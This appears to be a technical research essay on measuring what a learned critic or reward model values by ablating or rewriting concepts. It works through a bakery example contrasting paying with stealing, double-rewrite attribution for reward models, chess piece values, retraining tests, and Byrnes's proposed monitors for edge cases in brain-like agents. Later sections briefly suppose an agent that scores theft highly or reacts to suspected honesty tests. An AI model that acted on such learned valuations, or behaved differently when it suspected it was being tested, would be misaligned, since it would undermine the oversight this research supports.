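Both plans mention the bakery and the cake, so the copied activity still carries information about the original, and the replacement isn't independent of it. This is useful for changing the payment while keeping the cake, but misleading for measuring how much the whole component contributes, because the copy restores part of what the component carried. The writer can also leave traces of the original. "Leave without reaching for your wallet" describes no payment but implies that one was due, and the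 critic may respond to that implication.

Rewriting doesn't give the critic any new experience either, so its score for cake without paying is still a guess, however natural the sentence.

### Rewriting twice

A rewritten plan usually differs from the original in more than one concept. Its grammar, length or tone may change too, and all of these may affect a critic's evaluation. For example, Byrnes's two descriptions of the same trip to the gym had different valences. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that act as judges, divides the difference between a judge's responses to two texts into the effects of the intended change, accidental changes to content that should have stayed the same, other side effects of rewriting, and noise. It proves a limit on the error that accidental changes can cause in an estimate of what the judge is sensitive to. The limit rises with the size of those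 changes and falls as the intended change gets stronger, so measuring small effects requires especially clean rewrites.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to cancel some of these side effects in reward models. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to change one attribute of a text and nothing else. It tended to correct the spelling anyway. They therefore had it rewrite the new text to restore the attribute, and compared the two rewritten texts with each other:

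single rewrite: V(original) − V(rewrite without the attribute)

double rewrite: V(rewrite with the attribute restored) − V(rewrite without it)

For example, suppose the plain bakery critic adds 0.6 for tidy wording and the original plan is clumsily worded. The original scores 5, the tidy version without paying scores 3.1, and the tidy version with paying restored scores 5.6. The single rewrite attributes 5 − 3.1 = 1.9 to paying, while the double rewrite attributes the correct 5.6 − 3.1 = 2.5.

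Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and removed the typos, which gave a score of −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with "It" again, also scored −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −2 points with a single rewrite and 0 with a double rewrite. Across the dataset, adding more typos moved the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

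In another test, they measured how much a review's length affected a sentiment classifier, an effect that should also be close to zero. They made the long reviews in their sample increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing long and short reviews showed a false effect that grew as this correlation rose. The single rewrite gave estimates much closer to zero, but they still drifted as the correlation rose, while those from the double rewrite did not.

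The correction also mattered for real reward models. Simple comparisons of texts with and without an attribute gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. One answer about the history of shooting games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117. It scored 0.155 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite but only 0.007 with the double rewrite, so most of the gain probably came from GPT-4o polishing the text.

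### Errors that survive the second rewrite

The proof behind the method assumes that the score splits into two parts:

V = f(target attribute, features that never change) + g(accidental changes)

The double-rewrite difference is then f with the attribute minus f without it, plus the difference between two values of g. If GPT-4o makes the same kinds of accidental changes in both directions, the g terms cancel on average. They may not cancel for a single pair, so a researcher interested in one plan should rewrite it many times. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that the method can work but don't guarantee that it always will.

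One of their own examples violates the assumption about direction. A text listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. GPT-4o changed this to "unable to" when asked for a negative tone, then changed it back when asked for a positive one. The original scored 0.107, the negative version 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109. The double rewrite therefore gives 0.070 as the effect of positive sentiment, but the negative version also misinforms the reader, and the reward model may have penalised that. The second rewrite can't cancel any such penalty because only one of the two texts being compared contains the error.

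The split can fail too. Suppose tidy wording adds 1 to the score of an honest plan and nothing to the score of a theft. The clumsy original scores 5, the theft 2.5 and the restored plan 6, so the double rewrite gives 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. That is correct for a tidily worded plan, but in the original plan paying was worth 2.5, which the single rewrite happens to give.

A rewriter may also replace a concept with its opposite when the researcher only wanted it removed. In one dataset, a mild recommendation of bouillabaisse was labelled "negative" and scored 0.100. GPT-4o rewrote it to call the soup "wonderful", which scored 0.102, and then rewrote that version to call the soup "disappointing", which scored 0.051. The single rewrite puts the effect of positive sentiment at 0.002 because it compares strong praise with mild praise, while the double rewrite puts it at 0.052 because it compares strong praise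 with criticism.

"Without paying" is just as ambiguous. If the payment is left out of the text, the critic may infer one from the cake, and the score may not change. Stating that no payment is made turns the plan into a theft, and making the cake a free sample gives a third plan. The researcher has to choose among these before writing, and then read the rewrites, since Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

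### How well rewriting has done since

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to study length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Reward models, language models acting as judges, and people chose between the same pairs of rewritten answers. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and disagreed about them only around 15% of the time. They disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness. A large attribution therefore can't show that a critic is faulty without a comparison to what people want.

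The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one, and average disagreement fell to 32.5%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also trains reward models on rewritten answers, although it calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable.

A further check is to make the change in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose which behaviours a reward model rewards. Each behaviour was then added to the lower-scoring of two answers, which should raise its score, and removed from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. In the best case, 48.4% of the proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's proposals for the same reward model.

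These tests compare each rewrite with its original, so polish would help a proposal pass the addition test and hurt it in the removal test. Consistent with this, more proposals passed the addition test than the removal test in eight of the nine combinations of fully trained explainer and reward model (in one, 65.3% against 58.6%). The same gap could appear if other parts of the answer compensated for the behaviour the researchers removed. Requiring a proposal to pass both tests gives some protection against polish, because polish alone can't raise one score and lower the other.

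The most discouraging evidence comes from *LIBERTy*, in which Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built texts with known counterfactuals. For a set of job applications, they specified how an applicant's gender, education, experience and other attributes affect one another. GPT-4o wrote each application from a list of these attributes, a template and some personal details. To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one attribute, updated everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and details.

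They did the same for medical self-reports and interviews with nurses, then tested whether explanation methods ranked the effects of different changes correctly. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored 0.49, about the same as random guessing. Finding the most similar existing text that had the changed attribute scored 0.74 with the best measure of similarity. LEACE, which they tested only on the medical texts, scored 0.46.

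On an earlier benchmark, rewriting had beaten the search for similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people had written that benchmark's counterfactuals by editing texts, and language models imitate such edits well. Their results don't rule out the double rewrite, since the method they tested rewrites each text only once. Their counterfactuals also include everything that follows from a change, so they measure total effects. The search for similar texts would fail in the bakery, because no plan there includes cake without paying.

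### Removing a piece from a chessboard

Chess engines, programs that score chess positions, avoid most of the problems that wording causes. The board shows every piece, so a researcher can remove exactly one and have the engine score the new position from scratch.

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) define a piece's value as the engine's score with the piece minus its score without it. They used Stockfish 17 to calculate about 12 million such values from grandmaster games played in 2023. They never removed kings, because the rules don't allow a board without one. They also couldn't get a value for about 1% of pieces, partly because some other removals are illegal. In a game from the 2023 world championship, a black rook on g6 shielded its king. Without the rook, White could capture the king on the next move, which the rules forbid, so this method can't value the rook even though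 the king depends on it. Tang and colleagues did not check whether these missing values bias their averages.

Even with legal removals, a rook came out at 3.77 pawns instead of the usual 5, and a queen at 5.14 instead of 9 or 10. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish's developers calibrate its scores to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Once a player is clearly losing, losing more material hardly changes those chances.

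A formula from Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, illustrates this. It converts a score s, in hundredths of a pawn, into White's chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368s))

From an even position, losing 1 pawn's worth of material lowers the chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points, losing 5 lowers it by 36.3, and losing 9 lowers it by 46.5. Measured by these drops, a rook is worth 4.0 pawns and a queen 5.1. Tang and colleagues didn't measure probabilities, so the close match may be partly luck, but any critic whose scores level off would undervalue a plan's most important concepts in the same way.

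Spinnato calculates Shapley values with the chess pieces as inputs, so he must score boards with many different sets of pieces. He keeps both kings on every board and scores a board with only the kings as 0.5, a draw. If removing pieces makes a position illegal, he switches whose turn it is, and if it is still illegal, he scores it as 0.5. In one position, a white pawn turned out to help Black because it blocked a checkmate, which a player can confirm on the board.

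Both repairs can distort a piece's value. Suppose it is White's turn and someone removes a piece that shields the black king. Switching the turn makes the position legal but gives Black an extra move, so the measured difference combines the value of the shield with the value of the move. Giving Black the move in the original position as well, where the rules allow it, would cancel the effect of the extra move, just as the double rewrite cancels the effect of polish. The default of 0.5 is harder to justify, because if White's chance of winning is 0.9 and removing a white piece leaves an illegal board, the piece gets a value of 0.4 in that comparison regardless of its role in the position.

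Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value isn't the change that would follow from removing it, and that many of the boards used to calculate it could never arise from the game. The method also can't give the king any value, even in one of his examples where the best move is a king move. Some concepts may have the same problem. Removing "the agent itself" from a plan, for example, may leave no plan to score.

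### The choice of test plans

A researcher who rewrites many plans and averages the results also has to choose which plans to include. Survey researchers face a similar choice in conjoint analysis, where respondents pick between invented profiles, such as two political candidates with randomly assigned attributes. Most studies make every value of an attribute equally likely, which produces many unrealistic combinations.

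In an experiment of this kind with 1,583 people, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) reanalysed the data in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, matching the other attributes to those of real members of Congress. The effect became +5.69 points with Democrats' attributes and −1.98 with Republicans'. They simulated the new designs from a model fitted to the original answers, so these figures depend on that model. Party itself accounted for less than a fifth of the shift for Democrats, and the rest came from many smaller differences, such as positions on defence.

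The gated critic has the same kind of interaction, since paying is worth 12.5 with cake and 2.5 without. The average value of paying is 7.5 if half the test plans include cake, and 12.5 if they all do, as every plan with a payment did in training.

### An agent that doesn't plan in words

A researcher would have to induce the edited thought in the brain-like agent that Byrnes describes, because nobody can type a plan directly into it. The researcher might ask the agent to imagine leaving the bakery without paying, or make its card fail there. The agent might then think of a theft, a free sample or a promise to pay tomorrow. It might also think about the request itself, which is the kind of mix-up Byrnes feared in a search for "human flourishing". The monitoring assessors he proposes could help identify which thought occurred, if developers had trained them on the right concepts.

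The idea behind the double rewrite could still be useful. Suppose the plain critic's agent dislikes being asked to imagine things, which lowers the score of any requested thought by 1. Its own plan to buy a cake scores 5, and the theft it imagines on request scores 1.5, so comparing them attributes 3.5 to paying. If the researcher also asks it to imagine buying the cake, that thought scores 4, and comparing the two requested thoughts gives the correct value of 2.5.

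This works only if both requests have the same side effect. If the agent suspects that the request to imagine a theft is a test of its honesty, and the suspicion lowers the score by another 3, the attribution rises to 5.5. Sending each request to a separate copy of the agent would at least prevent one request from influencing the response to the other.

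## Test the attribution before relying on it

Four checks can expose some bad attributions without changing the critic under study. Each of them can also pass an attribution that is wrong.

### Measure the distance from natural states

Besides the earth mover's distance, which compares groups of states, Grant and colleagues used three measures that apply to a single altered state. Local PCA distance measures how far the altered state lies from the main directions in which nearby natural states differ. Reconstruction error measures how badly a weighted mix of natural neighbours reproduces the state. A density score estimates how common such states are.

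Suppose again that the bakery sells smaller cakes at proportional prices, so that natural plans lie on the line C = P. A plan for cake without payment is 0.71 from this line, and a plan for cake with half a payment is 0.35 from it. A plan for three cakes and three payments lies on the line, so if nobody had ever bought more than one cake, the density score would flag this plan but the first two measures would not.

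Liu and Chen found that checking one unit at a time usually misses new combinations of familiar values. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a layer outputs h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. Copying h₂ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes the output from 1 to −1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

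Since some unfamiliar states do no harm, they also propose a rough test for harm. The researcher finds the closest point among nearby natural states, subtracts it from the altered state, and checks whether adding that difference to natural states changes the output. For cake without paying, the closest natural plan is half a cake for half the payment, so the difference is +0.5 cake and −0.5 payment.

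The gated critic fails this test because adding the difference to the half purchase lowers its score from 2.5 to −7.5. The plain critic passes because the two changes cancel, but no reward supports its score of 2.5 for a free cake. The critic V = 5C fails even though it doesn't depend on payment, so zeroing the payment can't mislead anyone. The test can therefore pass a critic with an unsupported score and fail one for which zeroing the payment is harmless.

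A researcher also should not simply choose the replacement with the smallest distance. In the gated critic, distance and attribution shrink together, so the researcher would end up with the replacement that left the most of the concept's contribution to the plan's value in place.

### Compare separately trained critics

If training didn't determine the score of an altered plan, critics that started from different random weights may score it differently. A researcher can test this by training several critics on the same record and ablating the concept of paying in each. If the resulting attributions vary widely, the record didn't determine the attribution, though each one can still be right for its own critic.

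A narrow spread is harder to interpret. Take linear critics whose starting weights for cake and paying, a₀ and b₀, are random with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Gradient descent on the bakery record gives paying a final weight of

b = 2.5 + (b₀ − a₀)/2

Across critics, b has a standard deviation of α/√2, which is about 0.007 when α is 0.01 and about 7 when α is 10. The evidence about paying is the same in both cases. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a general version for linear models with too little data to determine their weights. The disagreement among these models is noise left over from the start of training, and a training setting controls its size.

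Researchers have tested disagreement on world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the models' actual errors near the training data, but only 0.027 away from it. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 for predictions one step ahead in familiar situations, and a weaker one for predictions further ahead. Disagreement seems least reliable for unfamiliar states, which are the ones we need a warning about when ablating a concept.

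### Why agreement can be shared error

Each critic's attribution can be written as

attribution = correct value + shared error + individual error

Averaging over many critics reduces their individual errors but not the error they share, and the spread between critics measures only the individual errors. If the aim is to recover the reward source's −3 for paying, linear critics that start near zero have a shared error of 5.5 and almost no individual error, so their estimates are all close to 2.5.

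*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a group of n unbiased reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base can share errors that averaging cannot remove. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model gave one of several answers the highest score, other models with the same pretraining seed overrated that answer too. Similar training data or architectures can also produce shared errors, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).

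Making the critics more independent helps, but only partly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared predictors that shared most of their layers with fully separate ones. Separation halved their overconfidence, but 100 steps ahead their error ranges still contained the true value only 15% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. In the bakery, even critics that shared nothing else would be trained on the same record, which contains no free cakes.

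### Remove the concept in steps

Lowering a concept gradually can separate backups from counterweights, and it can also show where a critic's behaviour changes. A third critic that fits the bakery record tolerates small underpayments and punishes large ones:

late-gated critic: V = 2.5C + 2.5P − 20 max(0, C − P − 0.5)

With cake held at 1, the scores are:

| Payment left | Plain | Gated | Late-gated |
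|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 4.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 3.75 | −1.25 | 3.75 |
| 25% | 3.1 | −4.4 | −1.9 |
| 0% | 2.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |

The late-gated critic's score bends at 50%, so the researcher can tell that most of its 12.5 comes from a penalty that small changes don't trigger. The gated critic has a similar penalty, but its score doesn't bend because the penalty starts as soon as the payment falls short. A straight line is therefore no evidence that a critic learned to score the plans along it.

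The researcher should lower only one concept. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function (x₁ − x₂)². If both inputs fall together from 1 to 0, the output stays at 0, and a method that adds up slopes along the way credits neither input. Yet lowering either one alone raises the output to 1. Lowering the cake and paying concepts together would likewise cover only plans on which the plain and gated critics agree.

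### Compare replacement methods

When replacement methods give very different attributions, the researcher has to decide which one matches the question. Agreement is also worth checking, because the methods may have had no way to disagree. For example, mean and resample ablation give identical attributions for both the plain and the gated critic because each critic's score falls in a straight line, and neither method uses any experience of cake without paying.

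Li and Subramani found little agreement between two methods for estimating which components of a language model matter for a task. The methods' scores had a correlation of 0.36. Of all the components that either method selected, both selected only 23%. When one method chose components for two different tasks, the overlap was 56%, so the selection depended more on the method than on the task.

They also compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type. For logic problems, the same components appeared repeatedly across examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing the random set. Consistent results across plans therefore don't remove the need for a control.

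Another check that takes little compute, listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is whether the attributions add up to the difference in value between the full plan and the empty one. In the plain critic, zeroing attributes 2.5 each to cake and paying, which adds up to the correct total of 5. In the gated critic, it attributes 2.5 to cake and 12.5 to paying, and the total of 15 is too high by 10, the size of the theft penalty. The check is useless for Shapley values, which add up by construction. It also misses errors in the plain critic, which passes even though both of its attributions conflict with the reward source.

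### Byrnes's signs of an edge case

In a brain-like agent, the researcher could also watch how the rest of the system responds to the altered plan. Byrnes suggests four signs that an agent has reached an edge case, where its learned preferences and concepts break down. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect edge cases in an agent's ordinary thinking, but he has not tested the signs on ablated plans.

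One sign is an unusually wide range of uncertainty in the thought assessors' forecasts. An assessor that predicts a range of valences might widen it when the payment is removed from the plan. But the assessor learned to produce its ranges and its forecasts from the same plans, so its range for an unfamiliar plan may be as unreliable as its forecast.

The assessors might also disagree in new ways. Suppose one predicts a sweet taste and another detects whether an ethical person would carry out the plan, and both gave high readings for every cake the agent bought. If the plan no longer includes payment, the first reading may stay high while the second drops. The monitor would then flag the plan because the combination is new, even though each reading is normal by itself. It would miss the problem if no assessor responded to the payment.

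A third sign is a reward prediction error that flips between positive and negative, as if the agent were torn between different aspects of a plan. The agent might think of the free cake, then of the baker, then of the cake again. Scoring the plan once can't reveal this, so the researcher would have to let the agent keep thinking, and meanwhile it might restore the payment to the plan.

Finally, the world-model may settle into a state to which it assigns very low probability. Checking for this is close to computing a density score and doesn't depend on the critic, so it can miss states outside the critic's experience. For example, an agent that has watched films about thieves may treat getting cake without paying as plausible, although its critic has never received a reward for it.

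Byrnes thinks it will be harder to decide what the agent should do at an edge case. One of his options is to force the valence negative whenever the monitor detects an edge case, so that the agent avoids plans it doesn't understand. This would distort ablation. If every flagged plan scored −1, any concept whose removal triggered the monitor would be credited with a contribution of 5 − (−1) = 6 in the cake plan, whatever it actually contributed. To avoid this, the researcher would need to read the valence guess before the rule took effect.

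### Retraining tests

Retraining is meant to make the altered inputs resemble the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses it to compare methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. The paper's test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images. Those networks should lose more accuracy when the ranking is better.

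Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from a large set of photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information. Three common methods of ranking pixels by importance did no better than a random ranking under ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, although all three had seemed to work without retraining.

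They also ran ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

In the bakery example, ROAR would set paying to 0 in every training plan and train a new critic. That critic would learn that cake is worth 5 and would be just as accurate as the original, so paying would seem unimportant. Removing only the cake would make cake seem unimportant too. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features cause this problem and test several levels of removal to detect it.

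They also acknowledge a more basic objection, that the retrained network is not the one that produced the ranking. This objection is decisive for a safety researcher because retraining from scratch gives the same new critic whether the original was plain or gated. The result therefore contains no information about the original's aversion to theft.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues (2021) argued that when a text classifier was not trained on inputs with missing words, its random starting weights influence the explanation. They compared five ways of removing words, using ten random seeds, and found that some disturbed the classifiers more than others. Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, includes inputs with missing words in the original training, so the model being tested is the same one that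 is used.

For the bakery agent, that would mean hiding the payment in some training plans while leaving the rewards unchanged. Ablation would then attribute 0 to paying, which is correct for deleting the payment alone but doesn't measure how theft would change the plan's value.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the same idea throughout the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model learns by filling in masked words, so it has an internal representation of missing information. A special layer adds up the contributions of named concepts. The model scored within about 10% of similar models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues call an intervention valid if training prepared the model for the altered state, but for concepts they require only that an edit stay within the range of observed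 values. Setting paying to 0 would meet that requirement, even though that 0 never occurred together with a cake in the critic's training.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) question ROAR's scores in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They prove that a ranking can score better after losing all its information about the model. In their experiments, blurring the rankings improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes a method remove pixels in clumps, which removes more of the object. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a solid block of the same size was removed. A method that removed whole clusters of related concepts from a plan might likewise score better than it should.

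Cai and colleagues blame ROAR's poor results partly on pixels with negative attributions. These stay in the image when the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and a retrained network can learn from them. They propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead and retraining only the final layer, which is about 100 times faster and preserves most of the original network. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also retrains only lightly, and found that explanations were similar before and after. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) skips retraining and regenerates the input without the content being tested, using an equal number of random deletions as a control.

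Light retraining weakens the objection that the retrained critic is a different critic, but doesn't remove it. The final layer may be what turns concepts into a score, so retraining it could replace what the researcher wanted to measure.

### Try the method where the answer is known

In a known-answer test, the researcher sets the concepts' values in advance and checks whether ablation recovers them. For example, they could set cake to 8 and paying to −3, generate plans in which the two usually occur together, train a critic on the rewards, and check whether ablating paying recovers the −3. *Learn to Rank* (2026) did something similar with images by adding a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. The classifier trained on these pictures came to rely on the circle. The first explanation highlighted general features of the object, but it shifted towards the circle as the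 method refined it against this classifier.

If ablation doesn't return −3, either it mismeasured the critic or the critic never learned the planted value. Suppose 50% of plans have both cake and paying, 1% have only cake, and the rest have neither. A linear critic that starts at zero learns the total of 5 about 200 times as fast as it learns how to divide it between the two concepts. If training stops once the critic scores the common plans accurately, paying will still have a weight near 2.5. Ablation would then correctly measure a critic that is wrong about the reward. To tell these cases apart, the researcher should compare the attribution with both the critic's actual weights and the planted values.

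The test is worth repeating with weaker correlations, a hand-built theft penalty, and a concept that has no value. A method that passes every version may still fail on a real network, where the concepts may overlap in ways that the artificial critic's didn't.

### Teach the critic the missing plan

The developers can fix the bakery example by adding a few training plans with cake but no payment, each of which the reward source scores 8. In any critic that fits the new record, zeroing the payment then changes the plan's value by −3, matching the reward source, as it did when the bakery gave away one cake in ten.

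But retraining has changed the agent. The plain and gated critics both scored buying above stealing. The retrained critic scores stealing at 8, so its agent will steal even when its card works. Retraining has also erased the gated critic's aversion to theft. The researcher could retrain a copy and leave the original alone, but the −3 would then describe the copy, and the original's attribution would still be 12.5.

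### A report on paying in the gated critic

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How far does this critic's score for buying a cake fall if the payment becomes 0 and the cake stays? |
| Answer | By 12.5, from 5 to −7.5 |
| Range across methods | 0 to 12.5 |
| Removal in steps | The score falls in a straight line |
| Another critic with the same training record | The plain critic gives 2.5 |
| Sum of attributions | 15 for cake and paying, although the plan scores only 5 more than the empty one |
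| Compensation | None, since cake stays at 1 |

The report should also state what support each altered plan has:

| Method | Plan that the critic scores | Met in training? | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Cake, no payment | No | 12.5 |
| Mean | Cake, half a payment | No | 6.25 |
| Resample | Original plan or cake without payment | Half the draws | 6.25 |
| Optimal | Cake, 0.96 of a payment | No | 0.48 |
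| Redraw the rest | No cake, no payment | Yes | 5 |
| Redraw paying | Original plan | Yes | 0 |

From this, the researcher can conclude that the critic, at the time of the test, scored cake without paying 12.5 points below cake with paying. They can also predict that the critic's agent will leave the cake if the agent's card fails. They can't claim that paying raises the reward, or that another critic with the same training would refuse to steal, because this critic didn't learn the −7.5 from any reward.
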